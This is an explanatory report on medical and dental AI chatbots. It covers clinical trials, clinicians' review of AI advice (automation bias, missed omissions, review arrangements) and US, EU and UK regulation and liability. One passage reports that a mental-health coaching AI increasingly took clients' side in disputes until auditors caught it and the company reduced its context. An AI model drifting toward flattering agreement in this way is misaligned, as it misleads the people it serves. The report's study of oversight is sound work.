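Trials take time, and some people have nobody to treat them in the meantime. Agweyu and colleagues note that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, while the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD average 3.9. Wu and colleagues respond to worries about harm from AI by asking "compared with what?" and note that their "do nothing" option could cause severe harm.

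Silent testing makes the dilemma especially clear. During Korom and colleagues' study, a young adult with chest pain died after AI Consult had logged several red alerts that the clinician could not see. Acting on them might have prevented the death. But a baby in the other group also died after red alerts that recommended oxygen, which the clinician may not have seen because the display was still unreliable. Releasing the tool earlier would not have helped that child unless the display had also worked properly.

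The trial's best estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients with the tool. If that held for all of Penda's 400,000 visits a year, waiting a year to use it would mean about 2,000 avoidable failures, most of them less serious than a death or hospital admission. The uncertainty range runs from 5,200 more failures with the delay to 400 fewer. On these figures, waiting would probably lead to more failures, and a clinic with few doctors could reasonably start using such a tool before anyone has proved a benefit, provided it can watch closely for harm.

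The argument is weaker for chatbots that advise patients directly. In the Oxford study, people with a chatbot did no better than people using a search engine or their own judgement, so those without one lost little. Many patients who can't reach a dentist can already ask ChatGPT. If a developer holds back a refined dental chatbot, the relevant comparison for these patients is between that chatbot and a general one, neither of which can drain an abscess or remove a tooth. A study with simulated cases could test the difference fairly quickly.

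Some clinicians can also use a tool while it is being tested. Penda introduced AI Consult to half of its clinicians first and used the other half as the comparison group. The later trial enrolled all its patients in under three months. An independent safety board reviewed the results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. The paper, however, appeared about a year after enrolment ended, when newer models had already overtaken GPT-4o.

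## What review by a clinician can and cannot catch

A chatbot can be out of date before a trial of it is finished, so many developers rely on a simpler safeguard, which is to have a dentist or doctor check the advice before anyone acts on it. For this to make the tool safe, the reviewer must have the facts needed to judge the advice, have time to read it, recognise any error, and be willing to overrule the chatbot. If each condition held for 88% of errors, independently of the others, the reviewer would catch only about 60% of them (0.88⁴).

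In a hypothetical set of 1,000 recommendations, 30 contain a severe error. A reviewer who catches 60% of these errors stops 18 and misses 12, so the rate of severe errors falls from 3% to 1.2%. But reviewers can also make good advice worse. If this reviewer introduced severe errors into 1% of the other 970 recommendations, the total would rise by about 10, to 22, and most of the benefit would be lost.

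### Facts that are not in the transcript

A dental case shows how much a reviewer may need to know that the chatbot was not given. In *Symbiotic intelligence in dental trauma diagnostics*, Krumsvik, Klock and Bratteberg (2026) gave OpenAI's o3 model one photograph of a young child's upper teeth after an injury. The model concluded that the pulp of a grey front tooth had probably died. It proposed extraction or a pulpotomy (removal of part of the pulp), but only after an X-ray of the root and a cold or electric test of the pulp.

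An experienced dentist agreed with the diagnosis. The dentist also noticed that o3 had left out contraindications, such as those related to the child's age, and the timing of resorption (the gradual loss of the root).

A photograph alone isn't enough to choose the treatment. An X-ray can show infection around the root, a fracture below the gum or the position of the permanent tooth above. In permanent teeth, the response to cold helps a dentist judge whether the pulp is alive. The dentist can also tap the tooth, check whether it is loose and feel the gum for swelling. A chatbot can interpret an uploaded X-ray, but it can't take one or touch the tooth.

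Like the chatbot, a dentist who approves its advice from another building cannot examine the patient. The dentist can spot a treatment that doesn't fit the description of the patient, but not a mistake in the description itself. If the patient's jaw is swollen but the notes are marked "no swelling", the dentist and the chatbot will both be wrong.

Even the experienced dentist may have missed a problem with cold and electric tests, which are unreliable in baby teeth and which the international trauma guidelines do not recommend for them. The paper mentions no objection to the tests, though it does report that the reviewers found o3 unclear about how care differs between baby and permanent teeth. This was a single simulated case, and both dentists were also the researchers, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how often it occurs.

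### Time to read

*For the record*, a review of voice technology, cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. If reviewing a treatment recommendation took as long, reviewing 1,000 of them would take 75 hours.

Some of the work of reviewing AI drafts is wasted. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) studied 75 health professionals in New York whose software drafted a reply to every patient message. They used only 19.4% of the drafts, and 80% of the messages received no reply, so for those messages the drafts only added reading. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, which found that drafts often missed the clinical context and could add to the editing.

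Sometimes the review doesn't happen. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE, Google's experimental system for interviewing patients and suggesting diagnoses. It interviewed 100 patients in Boston before their urgent care appointments, and staff sent the transcript and a summary to the clinician. In 16 of 60 completed surveys, clinicians said they had not had a chance to read either one. Staff had to store each transcript securely before emailing it, which caused a delay. Better software could remove that delay, but it would be harder to give busy clinicians time to read.

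### Recognising an error, or a gap

In a simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians checked 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. The physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one dealt with all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Yet 90% of them agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. If reviewers missed two-thirds of the 30 severe errors in the hypothetical, 20 would get through, rather than 12.

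Reviewing in practice could be harder than in Biro's study, where more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, because severe errors are usually rarer. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than half an hour. Reviewing a more accurate chatbot is duller, and a clinician who has lost skill by relying on it will recognise fewer of the remaining errors.

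Omissions are especially easy to miss because the reviewer has to work out what a complete answer would contain, not just check what is written. For example, a chatbot might give someone with a swollen face the usual abscess advice but leave out the warning about difficulty swallowing. Every line would be correct, so checking line by line would not reveal the omission.

More than 80% of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' benchmark were omissions. If 24 of the 30 errors in the hypothetical are omissions, a reviewer might catch five of the six wrong actions but only 13 of the 24 omissions. The reviewer would still catch 60% of the errors overall, but 11 of the 12 that reach patients would be omissions.

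A checklist helps clinicians notice missing information because each missing item leaves a box unticked, but it covers only the omissions that its writer foresaw. *For the record* provides a checklist for AI-drafted dental notes that includes the tooth, the side of the mouth, the diagnosis, medication, consent and advice on when to seek further help.

### Willingness to overrule

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead a reviewer to miss an error even when they have all the facts, plenty of time and the knowledge to catch it.

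The trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* randomly divided 44 physicians in Pakistan into two groups. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. One group received correct recommendations, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

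The group given errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

Automation bias may not explain the whole difference. The comparison group had good advice on all six cases, so a physician in the other group who ignored every planted error would still have had less help. A third group working without ChatGPT would have shown how much of the difference came from being misled.

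Explanations do not reliably help clinicians notice when an AI's advice is wrong. Bokov and colleagues describe a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In another study that Bokov and colleagues cite, explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained errors.

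Citations can have a similar effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer multiple-choice questions about skin disease, then showed them a retrieval system's answer and sources. The physicians judged whether the sources supported the system's answer and could then change their own answer. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

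In 48 cases, the physician's initial answer was right and the system's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and nobody assigned the supportive-looking sources at random, so errors that come with plausible sources may just be harder to spot. Still, a dentist does not necessarily make an answer safer by checking a citation and finding that it seems to fit.

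More suspicion would also lead physicians to reject more correct advice. When physicians in this study were wrong and the system was right, they adopted its answer only 64.3% of the time. Wu and colleagues likewise found that physicians often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested.

A better aim is to make reviewers suspicious of the answers that are likely to be wrong. The trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating based on assessments by three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't separate the effect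 of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than natural ones, since models tend to make some of the same mistakes.

### Physicians overseeing AMIE

Google has also tested g-AMIE ("guardrailed AMIE"), a version of AMIE that is not allowed to give patients individual medical advice until a physician approves it (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*). One part of the system interviews the patient, and a second checks every reply and rewrites any that contains individual medical advice. A third drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient with a diagnosis and plan. A physician reads both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

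Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, repeating each one with g-AMIE, with an early-career physician, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers were not allowed to give advice. The reviewing physicians did not know who had done each interview and were told to act as if they would be responsible for the outcome.

The reviewers approved g-AMIE's message, sometimes after editing it, in 93.3% of scenarios. g-AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was right in 81.7%, compared with 53.3% for the physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The human interviewers had no training in this unusual way of working, so the comparison probably understates their ability. Reviewing g-AMIE's work took about 40% less time than physicians had needed for a full text consultation in an earlier study.

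The approval rate is weak evidence of how well the reviewers were checking. Their edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in about four of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. Independent physicians rated the reviewers' final decisions favourably in half of g-AMIE's cases. In the others, they mostly thought the notes needed different editing. Some of this may be a difference in taste, since reviewers often shortened the notes. The reviewers did consistently correct invented details. But the good results came mainly from g-AMIE's drafts, and the study provides little evidence that review would fix a poor one.

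The reviewers were also limited by what the interview covered. G-AMIE covered 64.2% of the warning symptoms listed for each scenario, more than either human group. A good clinician would not ask about all of them, but a reviewer can't learn from the transcript how the patient would have answered a question that wasn't asked. Several reviewers wanted a way to contact the patient directly.

The Boston study used much closer supervision, with a physician watching every conversation live and able to stop it for any of four reasons, including potential harm. None of the 100 conversations needed stopping, but supervisors stepped in during three, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to clarify when to seek emergency care, and once to correct the date of an operation. By the rule of three, no stops in 100 conversations is consistent with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. Clinic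 staff had already excluded patients who needed emergency care, so the rate could be higher among people who use a chatbot without being screened first.

Live supervision requires a physician to follow the whole conversation, so it suits a trial better than a service meant to save time. After the conversations, a clinician saw 98 of the 100 patients, in person or remotely. An in-person examination can reveal facts that are not in the transcript.

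### Four ways to arrange the review

A clinician can approve every answer, review only those that software flags, audit a sample, or review answers after patients have received them. The table compares these arrangements for the hypothetical 1,000 recommendations with 30 severe errors, assuming that reviewers spend 4.5 minutes on each answer and catch 60% of the severe errors they read. The other assumptions are that the software flags 150 answers containing 24 of the errors, the audit covers 100 random answers after delivery, and any review after delivery comes in time to warn half of the patients.

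| Arrangement | Answers read | Hours | Severe errors stopped | Severe errors not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every answer | 1,000 | 75 | 18 | 12 |
| Review of flagged answers | 150 | 11 | 14 | 16 |
| Sampled audit | 100 | 7.5 | 0 | 30 |
| Review of every answer after delivery | 1,000 | 75 | 9 | 21 |

Having a clinician approve every answer stops the most errors in this example, but only if the clinician stays equally alert for all 75 hours. If having fewer answers to review helped the clinician catch 75% of the errors in flagged answers, reviewing only those answers would also stop 18 errors, in 15% of the time. It cannot stop the six errors that the software failed to flag.

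Flags for clinician review need to reflect how much harm an error could do as well as how uncertain the chatbot seems, or clinicians will not see the errors it makes confidently. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several models assess a case and pass it up through tiers, and if necessary to a clinician. The system often referred cases for human review when its models were highly confident, because they had rated the risk as high or critical. Expert feedback raised its accuracy on medical triage from 40% to 60%, but it still got two in five cases wrong.

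An audit of sent answers protects future patients. A sample of 100 would contain about three severe errors, and the reviewer would find two of them. Two errors are too few to estimate the error rate well, but they may be enough to reveal a bad instruction or an outdated document that affects many answers.

When clinicians review a chatbot's advice after the patient has received it, they need to correct any errors before the patient acts on them. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot run by the telehealth company Alan, whose general practitioners must rate each reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over the conversation. That is soon enough for most advice about a toothache, but it may be too late for a parent deciding whether to push a knocked-out tooth back in.

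### Oversight of 350,000 coaching conversations

The largest published example combines several of these arrangements. Scult and colleagues describe an AI coach that Grow Therapy, an American mental health company, offers to clients between therapy sessions. Clients had 352,649 conversations with it over about ten months, far too many for clinicians to approve one by one.

Oversight has three layers. In the first, design, clinicians wrote the coach's instructions and tested it with simulated clients before release. In the second, a separate model checks each message for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts. If the concern is serious, it pauses the conversation, displays crisis contacts and alerts the client's therapist. In the third, another model scores every conversation, and clinicians review a selection. They prioritize safety events, review long or low-scoring conversations more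 often, and include a random sample of the rest.

In the reviews, clinicians found that the safety model was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily, so the company adjusted the model's thresholds. They also noticed that the coach increasingly took the client's side in disputes with other people. The company traced this partly to how much past conversation the coach had access to, and reduced that amount.

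Clinicians confirmed problems in flagged conversations about four times as often as in unflagged ones, so the flags are informative, but they may still miss most of the problems. For example, if the software flags 100 of 1,000 conversations, and 20% of those are poor compared with 5% of the other 900, it catches 20 poor conversations and misses 45. The paper does not report how many harmful conversations all three layers missed. Three of its five authors work for the company.

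The coach also has an easier task than a treatment chatbot. Its instructions forbid it to diagnose, recommend medicines or change a treatment plan, and it refers such questions to the client's existing therapist. A dental treatment chatbot is meant to answer them. A coach's habit of agreeing too readily can build up over many conversations, so auditors have time to find it, but a patient can lose a tooth because of a single wrong treatment recommendation.

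A dental clinic could require a dentist to examine the patient before approving an extraction, a root canal or a prescription, and audit a sample of the answers about mouthwash. It could also measure the share of errors its reviewers catch by adding drafts with known errors to the review queue, and withdraw any approved drafts before they reach a patient. Thirty such drafts would give only a rough estimate. If the reviewers caught 18, the 95% confidence interval would run from 42% to 75%.

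## What regulators and professional bodies require

A clinic can adopt checks like these voluntarily, but regulators may require some of them before anyone sells the chatbot, mainly if it is legally a medical device. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom decide this largely by what the developer intends the product to do. A program sold for choosing dental treatments may therefore need permission, while a general chatbot may not, even if patients ask it the same questions.

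### When American law treats a chatbot as a device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
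2. It works with medical information, such as notes, single test results and guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. The professional can review the basis of each recommendation, and so does not rely primarily on the software.

The current version dates from 29 January 2026. It is not binding, but it shows how the agency interprets the law. The agency counts dentists as health professionals. Software that advises patients does not meet the third condition.

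A chatbot is probably not a medical device if a dentist types in that a tooth aches after cold drinks, with no swelling, and it lists root canal treatment and extraction with the guideline passages that support them. It is a device if it also reads the X-ray. Reading a phone photograph of a knocked-out tooth would make it one too, because the FDA counts any picture analysed for a medical purpose as a medical image. But the dentist can read the X-ray and type in the findings without changing the chatbot's status.

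The January revision loosened the third condition. Software that gives only one recommendation can still be a device, but the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The orthodontists' split votes in Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan's study suggest that dentists may not agree on when only one option is appropriate.

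Regulators treat urgent advice more strictly because a clinician who must act at once has little time to check it. Software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alarm is a medical device. Adding an alarm for infections that threaten the airway could therefore bring a dental chatbot under regulation, which gives developers a reason to leave it out. This is unfortunate because most severe errors in Wu and colleagues' benchmark were omissions. A standing list of danger signs would probably count as reference information and be allowed.

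### Corrections can change a chatbot's legal status

Practitioner feedback could also make an exempt chatbot a device. Under the fourth condition, the FDA expects recommendations to be based on information the clinician can understand and check. It advises developers to describe the data and validation results in plain language and point out missing inputs. Its examples of accepted sources include peer-reviewed studies, clinical guidelines and reference information from professional organisations.

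The American Dental Association's guideline on antibiotics for toothache fits that description, but a few hundred corrections from private practices may not, especially if nobody has checked them against outside evidence. With retrieval, a dentist can read the guideline passage behind an answer, but with a fine-tuned model the dentist can't see which corrections shaped it. The FDA has not ruled on a chatbot refined in this way, so a developer would be wise to ask the agency before assuming the exemption still applies.

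The exemption also rests on the assumption that clinicians will judge a recommendation well if they can see its basis. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, plausible sources made wrong answers harder to resist, which casts doubt on that assumption. The FDA's guidance discusses automation bias, but when advice isn't urgent, its main remedy is to give the clinician more information.

### Change plans agreed in advance

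A manufacturer that significantly changes a device normally has to make a new submission to the FDA. A chatbot retrained every month could therefore need 12 submissions a year. Since 2022 the law has let manufacturers avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which the agency reviews along with the device. Changes that follow the plan need no new submission.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the manufacturer's plan describe each planned change, specify how the change will be made and tested, and assess its benefits and risks. The agency reissued the guidance in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance covers all three routes to market, including 510(k), which requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent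 to one already on sale.

A dental developer might plan to retrain its chatbot monthly on corrections about toothache in adults, to reduce unnecessary antibiotics without missing more patients who need referral. The plan would have to state where the corrections come from, how the developer retrains the model, what score a new version must reach, and how the developer will tell dentists about the change. The FDA wants test data that are independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. It will consider automatic updates but suggests setting limits on them.

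Manufacturers have to follow the plan exactly. In one of the agency's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its plan, so it needs a new submission. A dental developer that replaced its agreed panel of specialists with whichever dentists were available could also need one. Departing from a plan can make a device illegal to sell, and the agency can seek to have it seized.

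In another example, a manufacturer retrains a patient monitor to give fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity must stay within a set margin of the original device's. This keeps small losses over successive versions from adding up to more than the margin. If a dental chatbot had a margin of 1 percentage point for severe errors, its severe error rate could rise by no more than that one point in total over 12 monthly versions.

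Monthly testing is demanding, though, because a developer that used fresh cases each time would need about 18,800 a year, based on the earlier figure of about 1,570 per test. Retraining quarterly would reduce that to about 6,300, which may be a better use of the dentists' time, since they have to write and grade the cases.

A manufacturer also can't use a plan to turn a tool for professionals into one for patients. The FDA gives the example of software that helps primary care providers assess skin lesions. A version for patients that analyses their lesions and directs them to a dermatologist would need a new submission, because the original plan did not cover the new risks.

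### Generative AI is still an open question

In September 2026 MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the American market used generative AI in a regulated way. A developer seeking FDA clearance for a dental chatbot might therefore find no existing device to compare it with. The agency has another route, De Novo, for new types of device with low or moderate risk.

The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices in August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. According to FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target*, the FDA proposes in the paper to judge risk on two scales and asks 26 questions, including how to assess a device's competencies before sale. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes one scale as running from giving information to acting autonomously,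 and the other as measuring the harm a wrong output could do. A chatbot that explains what a root canal is would rank low on both scales, and one that prescribes antibiotics would rank high on at least the first.

In *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA also asks about master files, which could let the company behind a general model give the agency confidential information for use in reviews of products built on that model. This would help a dental developer that depends on another company's model and can't see how it was trained. The paper changes no rules and states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. It leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. According to FDA Law Blog, the agency might need them for some of the controls after sale.

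### State laws and Utah's prescription trial

Several American states have passed laws on AI that gives health advice. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed professional. An earlier Californian law, AB 3030, requires clinics and doctors' offices to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their health and how to reach a person, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. These laws help patients know whether they are dealing with AI or a professional, but do not require anyone to check that the advice is right. Illinois went further in 2025 and banned AI from providing psychotherapy.

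Utah has instead relaxed its rules for a trial. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, to let an AI system renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the first state-approved programme in the country to let AI legally take part in decisions about renewals. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the programme covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Physicians review the system's output for the first 250 patients, and the system must refer some cases to a person.

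Renewing a prescription is easier than choosing a treatment, because a clinician has already prescribed the drug. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* says the system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It doesn't have to diagnose anything new, but it does have to detect when a patient's condition has changed.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first five months of results. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Per 1,000 requests, that is 720 recommended renewals, about 65 of which a physician would not have endorsed. Some of these disagreements may have been harmless differences of opinion. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and automation bias could have made them agree too readily.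 The state has begun an independent review.

At the time of that report, physicians were still checking the system's work. Even if none of the first 250 patients came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 1.2%, by the rule of three. The absence of serious harm in that group would therefore be a weak basis for ending physician review of drugs that people take for years.

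Another dispute is about what information the system needs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the trial should depend on access to each patient's existing health record, and weighs the advantages of the record against the information that American clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. That comparison is fair if clinicians often work without the full record. But a clinician who is missing a fact can telephone the patient's usual doctor, while a chatbot won't request the fact if it fails to detect the gap.

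Utah's medical licensing officials say they were blindsided by the state's trial of AI prescription renewals, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026). Their Medical Licensing Board wrote to the policy office in April, three months after the trial began. Utah can relax its own rules but can't waive federal law, under which the FDA considers software that makes recommendations to patients a device. A dental company that copied Utah's approach for antibiotics would still have to settle with the FDA whether its software is a device.

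### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its manufacturer intends for diagnosis or treatment, whether the user is a dentist or a patient. It has no exemption like the American one for advice that a professional can check. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, and the class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. Before sale, products in class IIa or above must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority. The manufacturer must supply clinical evidence and keep collecting it after the product goes on sale.

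A text-only chatbot that lists treatments for dentists could be unregulated in the United States but need a certificate from a notified body in the European Union. The notified body must also approve later changes that could affect the chatbot's safety or performance.

The AI Act will add further duties for AI medical devices that need a notified body, which it classes as high-risk. These duties include managing data quality, keeping logs and enabling human oversight. If a system keeps learning after sale, its developer must also reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The Act accepts changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment, much as the FDA does.

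These duties have not yet started, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Until then, a dental chatbot in the EU comes under the device rules alone for these purposes.

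### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. The main rules in Great Britain, which date from 2002, place much stand-alone software in the lowest class. Manufacturers in that class declare that their product complies and register it, and no outside body has to assess it first. In 2022 the government said it intended to move much of this software to a higher class. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor devices after sale and report serious incidents. Penda's experience suggests that such reports will reveal few of the software's errors.

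Regulators are still preparing new rules for generative AI. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* describes British and American officials discussing their separate efforts at a Boston conference in October 2026.

The General Dental Council regulates dental professionals, not software. Its *Standards for the Dental Team* require them to provide good care based on current evidence and authoritative guidance, and to obtain valid consent. A dentist who prescribes amoxicillin for an inflamed pulp because a chatbot recommended it remains accountable for the prescription. The council can act against the dentist, but it can't order the developer to correct the chatbot. The Dental Defence Union's survey showed that many dentists have no workplace rules on AI.

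The Dentists Act 1984 reserves the practice of dentistry for registered professionals, and defines that practice to include the kind of advice dentists usually give. Parliament wrote this with unqualified people in mind. It is unclear whether it also covers a company whose chatbot advises a patient to have a tooth out.

### What health and dental organisations can require

The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which handle text and images, recommends that governments require independent audits after release when these systems are used on a large scale. This would go beyond what most developers must do now, but the WHO has no power to approve or ban a chatbot, so the recommendation takes effect only where a government adopts it.

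Dental associations are in a similar position. The American Dental Association (ADA) publishes technical standards and a code of ethics, but state boards license dentists and the FDA authorises devices. The ADA's treatment guidelines may have more influence than anything it writes about AI, because developers can load them into a chatbot, score its answers against them, and cite them when arguing that the chatbot is exempt from the device rules.

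### One dental chatbot under three sets of rules

Suppose a company has permission to sell dentists a chatbot that reads X-rays and notes and recommends treatments. The company retrains the chatbot each month on the dentists' corrections and, after a year, offers it to patients.

| Stage | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale to dentists | FDA authorisation | Notified body's assessment | Often the company's own declaration |
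| Monthly retraining | No new submission if it follows an agreed plan | Notified body approves significant changes | Company assesses the change, unless a higher class applies |
| Offer to patients | New submission | New assessment for the new purpose | New declaration at least |
| Injury | Mainly state law | New product liability rules, plus national law | Negligence and product liability law |

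All three systems treat offering the chatbot to patients as a new use that the company must justify. The Oxford study suggests that this is sensible, because a test in which dentists supplied the findings is weak evidence of how well the chatbot works for people who don't know which findings matter.

The regulatory systems differ most over monthly retraining. The American plan gives a company the clearest permission to retrain its chatbot and the most specific obligations. In Britain a company may have to rely largely on its own judgement, which costs less but gives dentists less assurance that anyone has checked the retrained versions.

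None of the three specifies how many dentists must support a correction before it enters the training data, how to treat corrections that the chatbot influenced, or what rate of severe errors is acceptable. The AI Act comes closest on the second point. A company could follow a change plan perfectly and still teach its chatbot dentists' bad habits, if the plan's reference standard came from dentists with the same habits. The regulator would have to spot this when it reviewed the plan.

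### Who pays when advice causes harm

Permission to sell a chatbot does not settle who is liable for an injury. In the United States, a patient can sue a dentist for falling below the accepted standard of care, whether or not software suggested the treatment. Claims against the manufacturer depend partly on how the device reached the market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state claims over devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it held that manufacturers generally do not get this protection when a device goes through the lighter 510(k) route.

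The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make it easier to bring claims against developers. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. An injured patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Developers can also be liable for defects introduced by updates they control, so a developer that retrains its chatbot monthly could incur new liability each time.

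In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 also makes producers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, but it is uncertain whether software alone counts as a product. A patient may find it simpler to sue the dentist, unless they used the chatbot at home with no dentist involved.

The dentists who supplied the corrections have an even weaker causal link to the injury. Suppose 40 dentists each approve answers recommending amoxicillin, and a patient later has a severe allergic reaction after following similar advice. The patient would struggle to show that any one approval caused the recommendation, particularly if the developer fine-tuned the model. Holding the developer responsible is more natural because it chose the reviewers and decided how to use their votes.

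### Lighter or stricter rules

Business groups want predictable rules that vary with risk. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the FDA's two scales but warns that rules that are too loose or too strict could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It also asks for rules that work in real clinics and keep clinician oversight central.

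A second argument for lighter rules is that the FDA's 2022 guidance imposed conditions that Congress had not written into the law. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) attributes this view to critics including the chairman of the Senate health committee. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said the January 2026 revision would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the agency made these changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

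According to Applied Clinical Trials, the FDA's discussion paper suggests that products for patients may need tighter controls, because people without medical training are less able to recognise an error. FDA (2026) also says that generative AI may bring risks that older medical software did not. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency had received more than 500 submissions, with widely differing views, by the time the comment period ended.

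The two sides are partly talking about different products. Much of the argument for lighter rules concerns tools for clinicians, and the Nairobi studies give that part some support. However, Penda coached its clinicians, and nobody has shown that dentists would catch a chatbot's mistakes reliably enough to justify an exemption based on their review.

For patients, the evidence favours requiring a test with real users before sale. But strict rules for dental products can backfire if they don't also cover general chatbots. If a tested dental product is still two years from approval, a parent whose child has knocked out a tooth will use the general chatbot already on their phone. Its developer may never have had to show a regulator how it answers questions about knocked-out teeth.
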